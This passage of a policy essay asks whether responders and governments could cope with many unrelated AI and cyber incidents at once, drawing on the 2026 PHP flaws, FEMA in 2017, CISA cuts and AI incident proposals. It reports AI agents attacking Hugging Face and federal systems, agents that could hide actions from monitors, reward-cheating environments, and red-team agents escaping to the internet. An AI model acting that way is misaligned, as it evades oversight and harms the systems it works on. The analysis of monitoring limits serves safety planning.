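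These figures probably overstate the danger, because Linux suppliers often add a fix without changing the version number. Other counts use different units and are much lower. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* quotes estimates ranging from two million to more than five million exposed hosts.

Attackers were quick as well. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the following day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Not every suspicious request was hostile, though. Fastly recorded traffic from tools named after the flaws, and its senders had labelled about a third of it as defensive, such as a check on whether a server had the fix.

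Confirmed damage was tiny by comparison. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes a report by the security company Dream that attackers had broken into 25 servers through firewalls with outdated software. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some of its experts thought the early warnings had been too alarming.

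The responders deserve only part of the credit for this. A researcher told TechRadar (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026) that modern systems load programs at random places in memory, and that most of the attack tools in circulation could not reliably get past that protection. A flaw that was easier to exploit might have let in far more intruders that week. The case shows that responders could deliver a fix quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they delivered it quickly enough.

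More break-ins may come to light. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that victims usually confirm break-ins weeks or months later. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, and advised organisations to search their records back to at least that date. Early reports can also overstate the number of break-ins. Palo Alto Networks linked one at a European government to the PHP flaws and later withdrew the claim.

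There seems to be no public total of successful attacks in 2026 to compare with the count of flaws. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* mentions recent breaches at the Treasury's financial crimes unit, the CIA and the FBI, but does not connect them with the October flaws.

Nick Leiserson, who leads a cybersecurity centre at the Institute for Security and Technology, gave two House subcommittees a bleak assessment in December. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), he used three recent cyber incidents and one outage to illustrate the challenges, and asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". His testimony suggests how worried some specialists are, but four examples cannot show how often defenders fail.

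### Tasks that expanded quickly

Capacity is elastic if more money or effort produces more of it before the emergency is over. In 2026, some parts of the response were very elastic and others were barely elastic.

| Task | What happened in 2026 | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a website offline | Many organisations did so within a day | The owner's staff |
| Installing a finished fix | Administrators upgraded millions of PHP services in two days | Ordinary IT staff with instructions |
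| Coordinating the PHP release | Several people worked on it full time, eventually around the clock | People who already knew the project |
| Judging whether a reported flaw is real | Reports rose much faster than the number of reviewers | Experts in that piece of software |
| Repairing a deep fault in PHP | Work stopped and restarted over many months | A few core developers |
| Fixing unsupported PHP versions | A few people did it, some beside other jobs | Maintainers with knowledge of old code |
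| Checking for earlier break-ins | Organisations still had to search their records after installing the fix | Investigators, if the records exist |

The clearest case of buying capacity is Bank of America's hiring of 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Mythos appeared in April and news of the contractors came in mid-October, so the bank took at most six months to bring them in, and possibly far less.

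When one bank hires a thousand contractors, the world's supply of specialists does not necessarily grow by a thousand. Some of them presumably would have worked for other clients, and a small hospital could not have outbid the bank. Spending more money reallocates existing specialists much faster than it produces new ones. This helps an organisation with an unusual emergency but does little when thousands of organisations have emergencies at the same time.

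The PHP Foundation is a non-profit that pays for much of PHP's development. Its funding also allowed several people to work on the flaws full time and through weekends, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). The money bought more hours from people who already knew PHP, and they could not have kept up that pace for long.

### Tasks that stayed with a few people

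The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its director, and 14 contractors who mostly work part time. PHP now receives almost twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of developers has not doubled, according to Root.cz's *PHP Foundation je podfinancovaná, má jen jednoho zaměstnance na plný úvazek*. AI helps write the proposals, but a person with experience of the code still has to check them.

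The Foundation had tried to expand before the crisis. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team for the wider PHP community, with a grant that paid for one engineer for six months. After the first month, the engineer had not had much time to help PHP itself. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) adds that AI tools produce worse reports about PHP than about simpler software, so each report takes longer to understand.

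More staff might not have solved the whole problem. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) recounts that the developers had known about the underlying fault for two years. They did not see it as urgent at first, then changed their minds several times about how to repair it without breaking other people's extensions. They also admitted to management mistakes. An extra developer would have had more time for the repair, but somebody would still have had to decide which extensions to break.

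Older versions of PHP depended on even fewer people. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that no longer received official updates. Ondřej Surý was one of the people who prepared fixes for these versions. He maintains PHP packages for two Linux systems, mostly alongside a full-time job at the Internet Systems Consortium. If he had been ill that week, other maintainers might have covered for him, but no company could have hired and trained a replacement by the following afternoon.

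Help Net Security reports that the number of published software flaws often dips because analysts are on holiday or ill, not because software has become safer. This is a sign of how much depends on individuals.

Some software maintainers protected their time by accepting less work. In January, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free data-transfer tool curl, ended the project's rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. The equivalent for AI incidents would be to stop investigating certain kinds of failure, such as blocked attempts to escape a sandbox.

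### Whether a surge lasts long enough to train people

New specialists can slow a team down before they speed it up. Suppose ten experienced investigators take on five newcomers. For 12 weeks, the newcomers contribute nothing and each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, so the ten do the work of nine. The team then has fifteen working investigators and makes up the lost work in a little over two weeks, so the hiring increases its total output only after about 14 weeks.

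If the surge lasts eight weeks, hiring makes the situation worse, but if it lasts 18 months, the team gets through about 40% more work than it would have without the new hires. A manager therefore needs to know how long a surge will last, and people close to the surge in reported software flaws disagree. Surý told The Indian Express that reports to his employer rose sharply in 2026 and then returned to normal, and that few were serious. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the surge had peaked. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, expected things to get much worse and told peers elsewhere to hold on for about 18 months.

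The response to the PHP emergency was also unusually easy to expand quickly, because a few developers wrote one fix that millions of administrators could install without understanding the fault. Forty unrelated AI failures would have no common fix for investigators to find, although ordinary engineers could still switch off many of the systems. More people could therefore be brought in quickly for containment and clean-up, but diagnosis would depend on those who already had the skills.

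Organisations can borrow trained investigators faster than they can train new ones, but only if another organisation can spare them. In March 2021, the specialists who could have helped with the Microsoft Exchange breaches were still working on the SolarWinds breach.

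## How many crises governments can handle at once

Borrowed investigators cannot make decisions that the law reserves for a minister or the head of an agency. In the forty-incident week, engineers may switch off a hospital's scheduling agent and a forensic firm may explain what the agent did, but somebody in government may still have to decide whether other hospitals must stop using the same product. That decision takes a senior person with the time to understand the case and the legal authority to act. It often also takes enough public attention to make an expensive order acceptable.

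Very few people can make such decisions, so requests can wait a long time. Suppose one official must approve every order to suspend an AI system, and each decision takes half a working day on average. Under the same assumptions as the earlier table of waiting times, requests wait two days on average if 1.6 arrive per day, and four and a half days if 1.8 arrive. If a second official can also approve orders, the average wait at 1.6 requests per day falls to less than an hour. But a government may need new legislation to share the power, and two officials may decide similar cases differently.

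### Why governments respond in bursts

The best-known account of how governments divide their attention is *The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. They argue that specialised agencies and committees can work in parallel, so one office deals with farm subsidies while another deals with airports. When a problem becomes too large or too contested for the specialists, it moves up to the president or to Congress as a whole, which can deal with only a few major issues at a time. Other problems get little high-level attention until a crisis or a campaign forces them onto the agenda. The government may then do a great deal at once to make up for the delay.

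Much of the evidence comes from budgets. Researchers tracked yearly changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending, adjusted for inflation, from the late 1940s onwards. If the government had adjusted each programme in proportion to a steady stream of independent information about it, the changes should have roughly followed a bell curve. Instead, most programmes hardly changed in most years, moderate changes were unusually rare, and huge increases and cuts were much more common than in a bell curve. The pattern was stronger for spending, which needs agreement from many people, than for congressional hearings, which a single committee can arrange.

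This doesn't show how many emergencies a government can manage in a week, because budgets change only once a year. Scarce attention is also only part of the explanation. Some of the jumps reflect sudden, large events, such as wars, and Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern partly to rules that make any decision hard to reach.

Their account is reassuring about AI incidents that specialists can settle, because many offices can work at the same time. It is less reassuring about simultaneous failures at a bank, a hospital and a freight company if each needs a decision from the top. It also suggests that forty moderate failures could go without high-level attention for some time because none is large enough to draw it.

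### Three hurricanes and the California fires

In 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief in the United States, had to divide its staff among unrelated disasters. Hurricane Harvey struck Texas on 25 August, Irma reached Florida on 10 September, and Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September. Large wildfires broke out in northern California on 8 October. The hurricanes belonged to the same busy Atlantic season, but none of them caused another, and they had nothing to do with the fires.

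The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the response in September 2018. It found that FEMA was already short of staff when Maria struck and had to move people from other disasters where they were working. When deployments peaked in October 2017, 54% of staff were in roles for which FEMA had not rated them "Qualified". A second GAO review in 2020 found that 18 of FEMA's 23 groups of specialists had a quarter or less of their members free when Maria struck. Many of those who were free declined to go, citing burnout and the harsh conditions.

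FEMA responded much as an overfull hospital does in contingency and crisis care, with staff taking on work outside their usual roles. The 54% figure may exaggerate the problem, since an experienced person could lack the title only because the paperwork was unfinished. The overlap with the other disasters explains only part of the slow response in Puerto Rico. GAO also blamed the island's distance from the mainland and the destruction of its power and communications.

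FEMA did borrow several thousand employees from other federal agencies, and Congress provided more than $120 billion extra for response and recovery. The shortage of qualified staff lasted longer because, as with the cyber specialists, people could not gain experience quickly, even with more money.

### Planning for Brexit and for a pandemic

A government can also run short of capacity while it is still preparing for two emergencies. In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, which led to 22 recommendations. Two years later, ministers were preparing to leave the European Union without an agreement, and their contingency plan, Operation Yellowhammer, needed many of the same civil servants as the pandemic planning.

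The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, published in July 2024, that Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for a no-deal Brexit, had drawn people and resources away from pandemic preparation. The board in charge of readiness for pandemic influenza did not meet for about a year from November 2018. By June 2020, months into the pandemic, officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic flu exercise.

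Pandemic planning was easy to postpone in favour of Brexit work because only Brexit had a fixed date. A run of AI incidents could also delay emergency planning if governments moved planners away to respond to them, and nobody would notice the loss until they needed the plans.

The Inquiry blamed Brexit only in part. It also found that the government had prepared mainly for influenza, the wrong disease, and had spread responsibility across too many bodies, so completing all 22 recommendations would still have left serious gaps. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that the no-deal work had made the government better prepared, for example by teaching officials about the supply of medicines, which was useful in 2020. Two emergencies can therefore compete for staff and still require some of the same preparation.

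### America's centre for AI testing

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, so computing for 25 such investigations would use up CAISSI's annual budget, leaving nothing for salaries.

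CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed one director in April, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned three months later. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has run it alongside his own job.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its AI safety reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to political interference in the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

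CAISSI mainly tests AI models, so its budget is an imperfect measure of how many incidents the government could handle. But its staff are among the few federal employees who could advise a minister on what a misbehaving agent might do next, and they would probably have to stop testing new models to give that advice.

### One official with several jobs

President Trump announced the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office. All four already had demanding jobs. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

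The group has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also examine finance, energy, transport, agriculture, the emergency services, and threats to biosecurity and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That is a lot to cover for people with other work to do. The group's role so far is to advise and coordinate, and it does not appear to have its own investigators.

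On 18 November, Clayton told members of the House that the recent outages appeared to be unrelated, and the following Sunday he explained them again on three television programmes. On 23 November, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that he would also be acting national cyber director until the Senate confirmed a permanent one. During the outages, Trump was at a summit in Manila with Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. Rubio also answered reporters' questions about the outages, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

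Giving the work to one person has some advantages. Clayton can rank an AI incident against a cyberattack without waiting for two departments to agree, as an area commander ranks fires. The White House also cites his experience working with the relevant agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, and the nominee for the permanent post will advise him in the meantime. But if an intelligence emergency, an AI emergency and a cyber emergency happened in the same week, they would all go to him. How much this matters depends on how many decisions he can leave to deputies.

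### CISA's losses

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would normally be the government's link with power companies, water utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that the agency had been missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may be more involved than it appears, because the Force is supposed to coordinate with CISA's parent department, and CISA helped write the October guidance on AI incidents.

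CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce, or nearly 1,000 people, since January 2025, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*. The administration's 2027 budget would remove about 867 more posts and $385 million, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Senator Elissa Slotkin said the cuts would affect programmes that warn states and utilities of threats. In July, CISA staff had used those programmes to brief states about a danger to water systems.

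The administration says it wants CISA to focus on its core duties. Michael LoSapio, its nominee for director, told senators that more money does not necessarily bring more security. He may be right, and a count of employees can't show which skills the agency has lost, which House Democrats have asked GAO to find out. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA* notes that CISA's strategy, published in October, gives the agency 60 days to begin reviewing its services and capabilities.

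CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025, and LoSapio's nomination shows how competing demands on the Senate's attention can delay filling the post. His hearing on 19 November lasted less than an hour because the committee was considering many other people. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* adds that he would then have to compete with dozens of other nominees for time on the Senate floor before a Democratic majority takes over Congress in January.

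### What the existing plans assume

Several researchers have proposed ways for governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Most of their plans concern one emergency at a time.

RAND's 2025 report on loss of control found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures with regular exercises, and closer coordination between countries. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting. These steps would also help if several incidents happened at once, but the main recommendations include no rule for deciding which of two emergencies gets the available experts.

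The Institute for Law & AI's 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity* concludes that the US government has too few AI security specialists and cannot bring in outsiders fast enough. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest clearances can take six months to more than a year. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get a clearance. Others have a conflict of interest because they own shares or options in AI companies, which they may not want to sell for a few weeks of government work.

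The urgent work in the October 2026 cyber emergencies lasted days, but a specialist whose hiring began on the first day might have arrived the following spring. The Institute therefore proposes a national reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together and can start quickly. It also suggests paying contractors a retainer to be available at short notice.

Its report covers seven possible crises separately, but says that agencies could compete for the same people. It also warns that companies may refuse to lend staff when a crisis makes them especially valuable to their employers. This would be a serious problem for the reserve corps in a week of unrelated AI failures, because many suitable reservists would work for AI developers, security firms or research groups that were already responding. A reserve would add more if it included retired specialists, academics and people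 from industries unaffected by the failures.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega proposes a legal duty for AI developers to report incidents. Developers would write a "national security case", a structured argument that a model is safe to release. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate and require better safeguards.

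An agency would need about 15 people just to sort these notices if there were 20,000 incidents in four months, as estimated earlier. Ortega's scheme should produce far fewer notices because it covers only publicly released frontier models and the most serious threats. But its worked example is a single phishing attack, so the example does not show how the agency would cope with a surge.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

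The most detailed proposal concerns which incidents need an international response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria, which officials would apply in order:

1. **Cause.** Did AI help cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? Officials then escalate the case even if nobody has been harmed.
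4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach the top two of five levels of severity?
6. **Spread.** Does containment need international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

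Each incident ends up in one of three categories. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" calls for sharing information or lending help, and "discard" means no international action.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The fourth criterion made an important difference in the case of Grok, a chatbot that generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. A single image might rank as minor or moderate, but together the images were serious enough to escalate. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act and California's AI safety law for assessing incidents only one by one, which would miss such a pattern.

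Their solution does not cover failures with different causes. In the earlier example of four failures in a fortnight, officials would probably discard the bank's wrong refunds and the hospital's missed scans, since the harm was limited and stayed in one country. They might issue an alert about the faulty software library, and could immediately "escalate" the laboratory's copied agent as a possible loss of control. Each decision looks sensible, but nothing in the process would show that all four cases needed the same two forensic teams. Officials would consider a shortage of capacity under the sixth criterion, which covers the spread of one incident or one related cluster.

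The test also covered only ten incidents, and the researchers made the judgements themselves, as they acknowledge. Other officials might classify some of the incidents differently.

| Proposal | What it would add | Does it plan for several incidents at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Shared definitions, escalation procedures and exercises | Its main recommendations do not rank competing emergencies |
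| Institute for Law & AI | A reserve corps, retainers and faster clearances | In part, since it expects agencies to compete for experts |
| Ortega | Notice within 24 hours and a power to coordinate containment | The worked example is one attack |
| Gomez and colleagues | Common rules for international escalation | Only for incidents with a shared root cause |

Gomez and colleagues offer an idea that could close this gap. For ongoing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, they suggest that officials set a normal level and act when the rate departs from it. Banks monitor fraud losses this way. A government could apply the same method to the number of AI incidents waiting for a team, whatever their causes, and call in extra help when the backlog exceeded what responders could clear in a week. It would need a common list of open cases, which the voluntary American practices do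 not require.

### When incidents bring more capacity

A run of incidents can increase political capacity. Jones and Baumgartner describe sudden increases in spending as well as long periods of neglect. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", but after agents tried to break into federal databases, he created the Super Intelligence Force and obtained a voluntary agreement from the leading AI companies.

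On 13 October, the attorney general set up a task force to coordinate the Justice Department's AI cases and sort out overlapping investigations. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that prosecutors should notify it when they open a case and before they bring charges, if it asks them to. They can skip this step when public safety or evidence is at immediate risk, so the task force should not delay them in an emergency. Federal security chiefs formed a working group on AI and were preparing their second governmentwide exercise, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

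Congress held hearings the week of the November outages, and House Democrats had already introduced a bill to assess CISA's staffing needs. The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force's charter also covers whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report breaches.

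Most of these gains improve coordination but add few people who could handle a case. They also depend heavily on executive decisions and voluntary promises. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, so legal authority could also shrink.

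Public attention can also go to the wrong place. Senator Josh Hawley said that if the November outages were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Security experts quoted in Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) wanted a vigorous investigation even if the failures were random. Such pressure can win responders money and staff even when the failures are unrelated, but people apply it mainly to the failures they notice. A day without email drew far more attention than the cyber incidents reported by the insurance broker Marsh, whose clients had 105 in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May.

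New capacity may also arrive too late for the crisis that prompted it. After the disasters of 2017, Congress changed how FEMA prepares for and pays for disasters, but the Disaster Recovery Reform Act, which made those changes, became law in October 2018, more than a year after Hurricane Maria. A similar response to AI incidents could leave a government much better prepared for a second surge, but officials would have to handle the first with the people and powers they already had.

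## Whether AI responders or a general shutdown could relieve the overload

Hiring investigators and passing laws take months. Having AI systems do much of the responders' work might be faster, and so might a single order to shut down every system of a certain kind. The view that responders would keep up depends heavily on at least one of these remedies working.

### How much AI would have to speed up the work

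If the spread of AI multiplies incidents by m, and AI responders divide the handling time by s, the response teams' utilisation changes by a factor of

m ÷ s

so AI relieves the teams only if s is larger than m. If there are twice as many incidents and each takes a third of the time, the teams have two-thirds of their old load. If there are five times as many, they have 1.7 times their old load, despite the faster work.

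The part of the work that people keep sets a limit on s. If people must still do or check a share f of each case, the largest possible gain is

1 ÷ f

If people still do 20% of the work on each case, AI can increase the number of cases a team handles at most fivefold, however fast it is. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The gain is smaller if people have to wait for the AI. For example, if the AI does its 80% ten times as fast as a person would, each case takes 28% of the old time and the gain is about 3.6-fold. Teams can avoid this loss by working on another case while the AI runs.

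The ten teams in the earlier examples were busy 80% of the time. The table shows their utilisation if the AI's share of the work takes none of their time.

| Incidents multiplied by | People do half of each case | People do a fifth | People do a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% | 8% |
| 5 | 200% | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 400% | 160% | 40% |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the work left for people may fall on the specialists who are scarcest. Suppose ordinary analysts spend four days reading the logs of each case, and a specialist then spends one day deciding what they mean. If AI takes over the reading, the human work per case falls from five days to one. But if specialists were already the bottleneck and still need a full day per case, the organisation can't close any more cases.

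### What AI responders have done so far

The best independent evidence on AI responders comes from software repair. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for seven automated systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, and the systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. AI has improved a good deal since then. However, the organisers could test each repair automatically, and no automatic test can confirm why a hospital's AI agent marked scans as complete.

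Security analysts have used AI more cautiously. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked an AI model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical records or writing clearly, and they made the important decisions themselves. Using AI this way saves some reading and writing time but leaves people with much of the work on each case.

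People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR said in February 2026 that newer tools probably do save time, but it could no longer measure the saving well, partly because many programmers did not want to work without AI.

No one seems to have independently measured how much AI shortens a whole incident response, but the Hugging Face attack offers some hints. The outside investigators could not have read the transcripts in time without AI, though it made mistakes they had to find. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's staff and AI agents stopped the intrusion and began to reconstruct it with open-source models. In a different kind of work, Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half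 of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Some interventions may have taken only a minute, but a person who has to be available for half the tasks can't supervise many at once.

Screening alarms is probably the part of incident response where AI has advanced furthest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to slower AI investigators that need more. These examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

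This is close to Boaz Barak's idea of devoting a fixed share of computing power to safety. The automated part can grow with the number of agents, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon. But the number of people who answer the pages doesn't grow that way, so the screening has to become more accurate as the number of agents rises.

Anthropic ran into this problem in the spring, when it was checking its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for faults that reward cheating. AI tools reviewed every environment, but a person had to judge each one the tools flagged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and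 rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

These were faulty tasks, not AI incidents, but the queue behaved much as the overload argument predicts. Automated detection moved the bottleneck to human judgement, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic needed a halt to catch up, even though it had money and unusually skilled staff.

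### When the responders share the fault

AI responders might also fail for the same reason as the systems they investigate. The studies of correlated errors showed that even models from different developers share some mistakes. An investigator built on the same model as a misbehaving agent might believe the agent's excuses, or overlook a trick it would have used itself. After the July attack, OpenAI helped Hugging Face use OpenAI's models for defence. This was useful, but it also made Hugging Face more dependent on the developer whose models had attacked it.

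An agent could mislead its monitors without any shared fault. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

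Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) raise a more general concern in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. The Singapore Consensus calls for research on how to check it.

The usual reply is to use a different model as a second reviewer and have people check a sample of the results. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 alerts in the earlier estimate are serious. An AI system passes 1,000 alerts to people, including 180 of the serious ones, and dismisses the other 19,000. People examine the 1,000 and a random 5% of those dismissed. At half an hour per alert, this takes about 122 working days, compared with 1,250 if people read everything.

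The system has wrongly dismissed 20 serious cases. The 5% sample catches one of them on average, and there is a 36% chance that it catches none. But if a shared blind spot had made the system dismiss 100 serious cases, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one, and usually about five. Spot checks are therefore a good way to discover that the screening has broken down, but they miss most of the individual cases it wrongly dismissed.

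A second model can catch some of the 20 serious cases that the first one missed. If it also misses one serious case in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, only two of the 20 get past both. If the two models share some weaknesses and the second misses half of what the first one missed, ten get past both, which is still half as many as with one model. The possibility of shared faults is a good reason to distrust a responder that uses the same model as the AI under suspicion, but it doesn't remove the benefit of AI responders in general.

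### How one order can replace thousands of cases

In a general shutdown, responders don't need to work out which systems are dangerous. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers had crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, American air traffic managers did not know how many other flights were in danger. The FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport, without first establishing who was flying each one. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, most within a few hours.

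This was possible because one agency controlled the airspace, its controllers could speak to every pilot who was following the rules, and all the planes would have had to land that day anyway. Canada helped by accepting more than 200 flights that could no longer enter the United States. Airlines began flying again two days later under new security rules, but Washington's Reagan National Airport stayed closed until October.

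The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was narrower and lasted much longer. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and most other countries followed within days. Software on the planes could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Because the nearly 400 aircraft in service shared a design, regulators could ground them all without first inspecting each one. The FAA let the model fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and airlines had agreed to retrain their pilots.

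There is now an AI precedent too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Both were available again on 1 July.

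A way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order, not a misbehaving agent, so the episode provides little evidence about overload. But it shows that a developer can withdraw one model everywhere almost at once. The timing made this easier, because Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier and few organisations could have come to rely on them. Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, while new ones ran on an older model or the user's default.

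Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, who used it for defensive cybersecurity, and the suspension took it away from them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a group of American organisations regained access after two weeks. A general shutdown during a run of AI incidents could also stop the AI responders, unless they ran on a model the order didn't cover.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

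OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work between July and September 2026. Much of it was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | After the Hugging Face attack came to light in July | Some soon resumed under new controls, while others needed changes first |
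| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the same attack | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | After the same attack | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | After the incidents it disclosed on 30 July | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | After the same incidents | Most resumed after several weeks, but some were still paused on 31 August |
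| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal tool use with its most capable models | After the incident of 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI on how it used the September pause. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. AI responders seem to have shortened this shutdown, because people might have needed far longer than 11 days to find the same flaws.

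OpenAI's latest statement on its training appears to be from 23 October. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and has not clearly said whether all of those resumed. It will not continue training the model involved in the September incident. Anthropic does not seem to have published an update on the environments that were still paused at the end of August.

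These pauses were about as easy as a shutdown can be. Each company owned the systems, employed the people who ran them and needed nobody's permission. The pauses mainly affected research and testing, so customers could keep using released models. They were still more of a burden than the length of the main pause suggests. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused great expense and delay, and it examined its paused workloads one by one before resuming them.

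### The work that a shutdown postpones

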